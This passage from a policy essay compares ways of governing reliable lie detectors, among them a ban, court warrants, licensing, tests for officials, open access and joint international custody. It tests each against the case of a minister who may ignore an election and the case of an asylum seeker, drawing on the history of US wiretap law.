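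A government can also bypass the judges. A 1934 law forbade people to intercept and divulge messages, but the Justice Department decided it could listen as long as it did not divulge what it heard. According to Granick and colleagues, its wiretaps rose from six in 1940 to 517 in 1944. Today a separate law lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they send to Americans, without a warrant. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reported that the FBI's searches of this collection for Americans' data rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in 2025. A president who wanted to test his generals could similarly call the tests staff management to avoid needing a warrant.

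Requiring warrants would preserve the benefits of lie detection for criminal investigations. Defendants would share those benefits only if they could also apply for tests, and lenders, unions and weapons inspectors would get no benefit.

### Licensed operators and approved machines

In 2007 two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, were selling lie detection by brain scan. Greely and Illes (2007), in *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection: The Urgent Need for Regulation*, wanted the government to regulate the new methods. Greely, a law professor, sets out the proposal in his chapter *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection: The Need for Regulation*. Companies could not sell a lie detector until they had shown that it was safe and effective, the same rule the United States applies to new drugs. Researchers could continue to study lie detectors in the meantime.

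The evidence for lie detection by brain scan was thin. By March 2007, eight laboratories had published 12 peer-reviewed articles on it, but only three of the articles tried to tell whether a particular person was lying. The largest study had 31 participants. One laboratory's participants were all young, healthy, right-handed students at the same university. Greely also wondered what would happen if examinees silently recited multiplication tables during the scan, which nobody had tested.

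Greely's best argument is that ineffective lie detection "has only harms, mitigated by no benefits". But a poor test may still deter people who believe in it. Greely would also have liked to ban the polygraph, but thought it was too well established.

The proposal does not specify which agency would approve the machines, how accurate they would have to be, whether operators would need a licence or who would pay. In one version, operators would be licensed, as polygraph examiners already are in almost half of US states. Anyone could hire an operator to test someone who consented, but only on the kinds of questions for which the machine had passed a trial. Nobody could punish a person for refusing a test, and failing one could lead to a lost loan or contract but not a criminal conviction.

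This arrangement would keep most of the benefits, and it is the best of the six at keeping out unreliable machines. But it would do little about the dangers of reliable ones, which are what Keller fears. Official approval would make Ana's certificate more convincing and Ed's refusal more suspicious. In late 2006, No Lie MRI was due to test a woman on American television because she wanted to prove to her husband that she was faithful. According to Greely and Illes, she changed her mind. Her withdrawal is not evidence of an affair, but her husband might have thought it was.

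Greely recognizes that approval is only a first step. He writes that if a machine proved effective, society would have to decide how people could use it in hundreds of settings outside work. Until society decided, an employer could ask about loyalty using a machine approved for questions about theft, much as American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for a different illness.

Software is also harder to control than drugs, which need factories. In *A Mental Trespass?*, Sen, Haut and colleagues (2021) imagine a phone app that judges honesty from the face, body and voice. Anyone could ask about a person's politics or sexual orientation and know at once whether the answer was honest. Licensing would protect the value of an official certificate, but an employer who only wanted to satisfy his curiosity wouldn't need one. A hostile government would inherit an industry of accurate machines,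 trained operators and stored results. The agency could also allow new kinds of questions without asking parliament.

### Tests for high officials only

The Humanist suggests that people prepare for lie detectors by completing the sentence "It's OK to use it for ___, but not for ___." Its own answer is random tests of government officials, high and low. A narrower version would cover only the few hundred most powerful people, such as ministers, judges, generals and members of parliament.

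An independent inspectorate would ask officials about bribes, illegal orders and plans to stay in power unlawfully, using questions written into law. Officials who refused to answer would be removed from office. Operators chosen at random would run machines from rival makers, and failed tests would go to a prosecutor independent of the government. If 300 officials each answered three questions a year, a reliable machine would wrongly flag about one honest answer annually, so a failed test should lead only to an investigation.

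People who seek high office choose to do so, and they can do more harm by lying than anyone else. Testing them would also narrow the gap in power that worries Schneier.

The danger is that the people most able to stop abuses of power are also the most able to commit them. If a president took over the inspectorate, he would only have to change the questions, because he would already have trained operators, working machines and a list of every general and judge who could remove him. An inspectorate that reported to the courts and the opposition would be harder to take over, but it could not resist a president who was willing to arrest its staff.

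Cheap software would not make it harder to check whether officials were taking their tests, because the list of people would be short and public. These rules would not stop employers or spouses from using copies of the machine unless the law also banned other uses. Legislators could later extend the tests to clerks and teachers, and would have a personal reason to do so while weakening the rules for themselves.

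### Open access with limits on questions

If people will copy the software whatever the law says, restrictions may mainly keep it from those who obey them. *Transformative trustbuilding* argues for wide access on the grounds that it would decentralize power. A government that alone had a lie detector could quietly remove its opponents before most people knew it existed. If everyone had one, people could prepare for tests, compare machines and expose rigged ones.

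Under this arrangement, anyone could question anyone else with any lie detector whose maker published its error rates, but nobody would have to answer. The law would forbid questions about subjects such as politics, religion, sex, health and union membership. People who lost a job or a home because of a forbidden question, or because they refused a test, could sue.

Open access would keep nearly all the benefits for people who can choose whom to deal with. It would give much less to people who can't, such as a wife whose husband questions her every evening. A hostile government would have good lie detectors, but so would its opponents, who could check whether a new recruit was an informer. The government would still have an advantage, because it could arrest people who refused to answer.

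The limits on questions would be hard to enforce, because an employer could look for union supporters by asking innocent-sounding questions or analysing old emails. A law against inferring certain things would cover both methods, but a court would rarely know what someone had inferred in private. A later majority could widen little except the list of permitted subjects, but it could also make answers compulsory.

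### Joint international custody

Several countries could instead jointly own the only authorized machines and keep them in a neutral place. The other rules could resemble those of the American and Chinese centre described earlier. Named officials would have to answer other governments' questions on subjects fixed by treaty, and neutral operators would run machines that every member had inspected. A failed test or a refusal could lead only to an inspection.

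Scher includes lie detection among possible ways to check compliance with an AI treaty, but none of the advocates described so far has proposed holding the lie detectors jointly. The closest model is the equipment that Baker and colleagues describe for monitoring AI chips. Rival governments would vet that equipment together, and several of them would have to approve any enforcement action that used it.

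Joint custody makes it hardest for a later majority to expand the permitted uses of lie detection, because every member has a veto. Suppose there are five member governments, and each has a 30% chance of agreeing to a new use in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree that year is about 1 in 400. The chance could be higher if they share an interest in the new use. For example, they might all want to test their own generals.

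Under joint custody, a president would need his rivals' consent to use the shared machines on his own officials, but his engineers could copy them. Once copies were common, joint custody would protect only the treaty tests, which would preserve the benefits for arms control but do almost nothing for prisoners, workers or borrowers.

### The four tests side by side

| Arrangement | If the government turns hostile | Benefits that survive | Once the software is cheap and copied | Can a later majority widen its use? |
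|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on development or use | It must first build, buy or copy a machine | Almost none | Works against large firms but not secret private use | Yes, one exception at a time |
| Courts under warrant | It can appoint friendly judges or go around them | Criminal investigations, and defence if defendants can apply | Courts can reject other results but not prevent private tests | Yes, by adding crimes to the list |
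| Licensed operators | It inherits machines, operators and records | Most | Copies escape the licensing system | Yes, perhaps without a new law |
| High officials only | It can test the people who might stop it | Checks on corruption and abuse of power | Easy to see whether officials are tested, but other uses need a separate ban | Yes, by including junior staff |
| Open access with limits on questions | It has machines, but so do its opponents | Nearly all, for people who can refuse | Access needs no enforcement, but the limits are very hard to enforce | Yes, by permitting more questions or making answers compulsory |
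| Joint international custody | It can't use the shared machines alone but can copy them | Arms control | Protects only the treaty tests | Only if every member agrees |

A country could combine several of these arrangements. It might test ministers, let defendants apply to a court and ban all other uses. This would have more benefits than a complete ban, but it would leave machines in place that a hostile government could use.

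### A minister who may ignore an election

Suppose an election is six weeks away and the government is losing. A newspaper reports that the interior minister, who controls the police, has discussed stopping the count. Her opponents want to know whether this is true.

Under a ban, they would have to rely on documents, witnesses and officials willing to disobey the minister. But she would not have a lie detector either, so she could not use one on her staff to find the newspaper's source. Under open access, she could test them all that evening.

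If a leader's alleged plan to stop a vote count were a crime, a prosecutor could apply for a warrant. A judge might not grant one on the word of an anonymous source, and in the United States the leader could refuse to answer any question that might help convict her. The prosecutor would probably learn more by promising election officials not to use their answers against them, then asking whether she had told them to stop the count. This would work only if the prosecutor were independent of her government.

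If private operators were licensed, she would have no reason to hire one. But an official who had heard her discuss the plan could take a test and publish the result. She would then face public pressure to take one herself, as the governor of Querétaro did.

Compulsory tests for high officials are designed for this case, but random testing might come too late. If the inspectorate tested each minister once a year on a random day, the chance of testing her in the six weeks before the election would be only about 12%. The inspectorate would have to test every minister shortly before each election, and again before the handover of power in case she made her plan after losing.

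The wording of the question would also matter. At a 2007 discussion of lie detection, the American judge Jed Rakoff called omission the biggest form of lying, according to MIT's *Scientists: A good lie detector is hard to find*. He said practised liars leave out key facts instead of saying anything false. If the minister expected a friendly court to annul the vote, she could honestly promise to respect "the lawful result". A better question would be "Since January, have you discussed with anyone how to stay in office after losing?" The test result would have to go straight to parliament and the courts, because her own police could not investigate her.

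Open access would let every newspaper run its own lie detector on a candidate's speeches. If she were honest and made 500 public statements during the campaign, even a reliable detector would have about a 39% chance of flagging at least one. Her opponents would publicize that statement, and people who already distrusted her would probably feel they had been right.

Joint international custody would help little. A treaty on weapons would give foreign governments no right to ask about an election, and she could present any attempt as interference. An alliance of democracies might agree to test each other's leaders, but she could withdraw from it.

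### An asylum seeker with no evidence

Suppose 100 people apply for asylum with stories that nobody can check, and 60 of them are honest. If officials detect lies about as well as people do in experiments, they will be right about 54% of the time, disbelieving about 28 honest applicants and believing about 18 dishonest ones. A reliable lie detector would clear nearly all of the honest applicants and flag nearly all of the dishonest ones.

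One of the honest applicants is a man who says police in his country beat him for joining a banned party. Under a ban on lie detection, he could not take a test to support his account, and the official might not believe him. A warrant system designed for criminal investigations would not help him either, because he is not suspected of a crime. It could help if an appeal judge were allowed to order a test at his request and limit the questions to the beating.

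A licensed operator could test him if he could pay. No Lie MRI once assumed a price of $1,800 per test, according to Greely and Illes, though software should cost much less. He is traumatized and speaks through an interpreter, so a trial on healthy university students would be weak evidence that the machine works on him. The approval agency could also protect him by refusing to approve the machine for asylum cases until it had passed a trial with people like him.

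If only high officials took lie detection tests, an asylum seeker could not use one to prove his story. But an inspectorate might ask the interior minister whether she had secretly ordered staff to reject a fixed share of applicants. Her answer could help thousands of asylum seekers, though it would not show which of them were honest.

Open access would let him test himself on a phone, but the official would not know how many times he had tried. The official could also secretly run her own program during the interview. The list of forbidden subjects would be a problem because the man has to prove that he was attacked for his politics. If the law banned political questions completely, he could not use the test to prove this. If he could waive the ban, officials would soon expect every applicant to waive it.

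Countries that shared a testing centre could offer tests to asylum seekers and accept each other's results. But if an applicant's own government were a member, it might learn from its inspectors that he had applied and punish his family. The centre would have to keep his name and the recording of his test from every member state except the one deciding his case.

The two cases favour different arrangements, and no single rule about consent would work for both. The minister has power and will avoid a test unless the law compels her to take one. The asylum seeker needs a test that he alone can start, because if officials could compel him to take one, he would lose control of the questions.

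### Would early rules last?

Lawmakers could choose among these arrangements before anyone profits from a reliable lie detector. If they wait, it may become too well established to ban, as Greely thought the polygraph had.

The history of wiretaps is less encouraging. Granick and colleagues describe how, in early 1928, the attorney general forbade federal agents to tap phones. In 1931 the Justice Department allowed wiretaps in investigations of bootlegging gangs, and by the end of that year it had extended them to other serious crimes. Attorney General Robert Jackson banned wiretaps as unethical in 1940, but about two months later President Roosevelt authorized them for national security. In 1967 President Johnson asked Congress to outlaw nearly all wiretapping, but the following year Congress legalized it for a list of crimes.

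Most of these early rules were orders that the next official could reverse. The 1988 ban on most workplace lie detectors, an Act of Congress, has lasted much longer. No Lie MRI argued that the ban did not apply to brain scans, but Greely called that argument frivolous.

Early rules can also have unintended effects. Some US states allow only licensed examiners to detect lies but offer licences only for the polygraph. Greely points out that those laws may forbid brain scans even if the scans become far more accurate. Regulating what people may infer about someone, instead of naming a machine, would avoid this problem too.

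An early rule cannot bind a government that is willing to ignore the law, but it can make such a government act openly. If the constitution forbade loyalty tests, a president who ordered one would give his generals a clear sign of what he was planning, and some of them might refuse before he had tested them all.

### Is delay feasible?

Whether anyone can delay reliable lie detectors depends on which technology turns out to work. Delay is fairly practical if the technology has to read the brain, because developers would need special equipment and large amounts of data from people who agree to wear it. A few companies, investors and volunteers could then slow development by refusing to take part, as Keller asks them to.

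If language alone is enough to detect lies, much of the method is already public, as philosophybear's experiment showed. Governments cannot recall language models that people have already downloaded, and trying to stop such experiments would mean policing ordinary computers.

Developers still lack records of thousands of real lies, correctly labelled and told by people with something to lose. Countries might therefore be able to delay reliable lie detection by controlling these records instead of the models. A law could forbid tax offices, police forces and insurers from using old interviews to train lie detectors, and auditors could check whether they obeyed. Such a law would also slow the trials that Greely wants, because researchers need the same kind of records to test whether a detector works.

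Better data may not be enough to make lie detection reliable. If Loconte and colleagues are right that methods based on wording have reached a ceiling, a reliable machine would need some other signal, which would make restrictions on brain data more valuable. If they are wrong, those restrictions would slow work on brain-based detection while developers made wording-based detection reliable.

Delay would also affect some developers more than others. Governments hold many of the best records of real lies, and a dictatorship could order its police to hand them over. A moratorium that stopped only private companies and university researchers might therefore give a secret police force the first reliable lie detector, and nobody outside the force would know how the detector worked or how to test it. A moratorium that also covered public agencies would reduce this risk in democracies, but dictatorships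 could still develop the technology.
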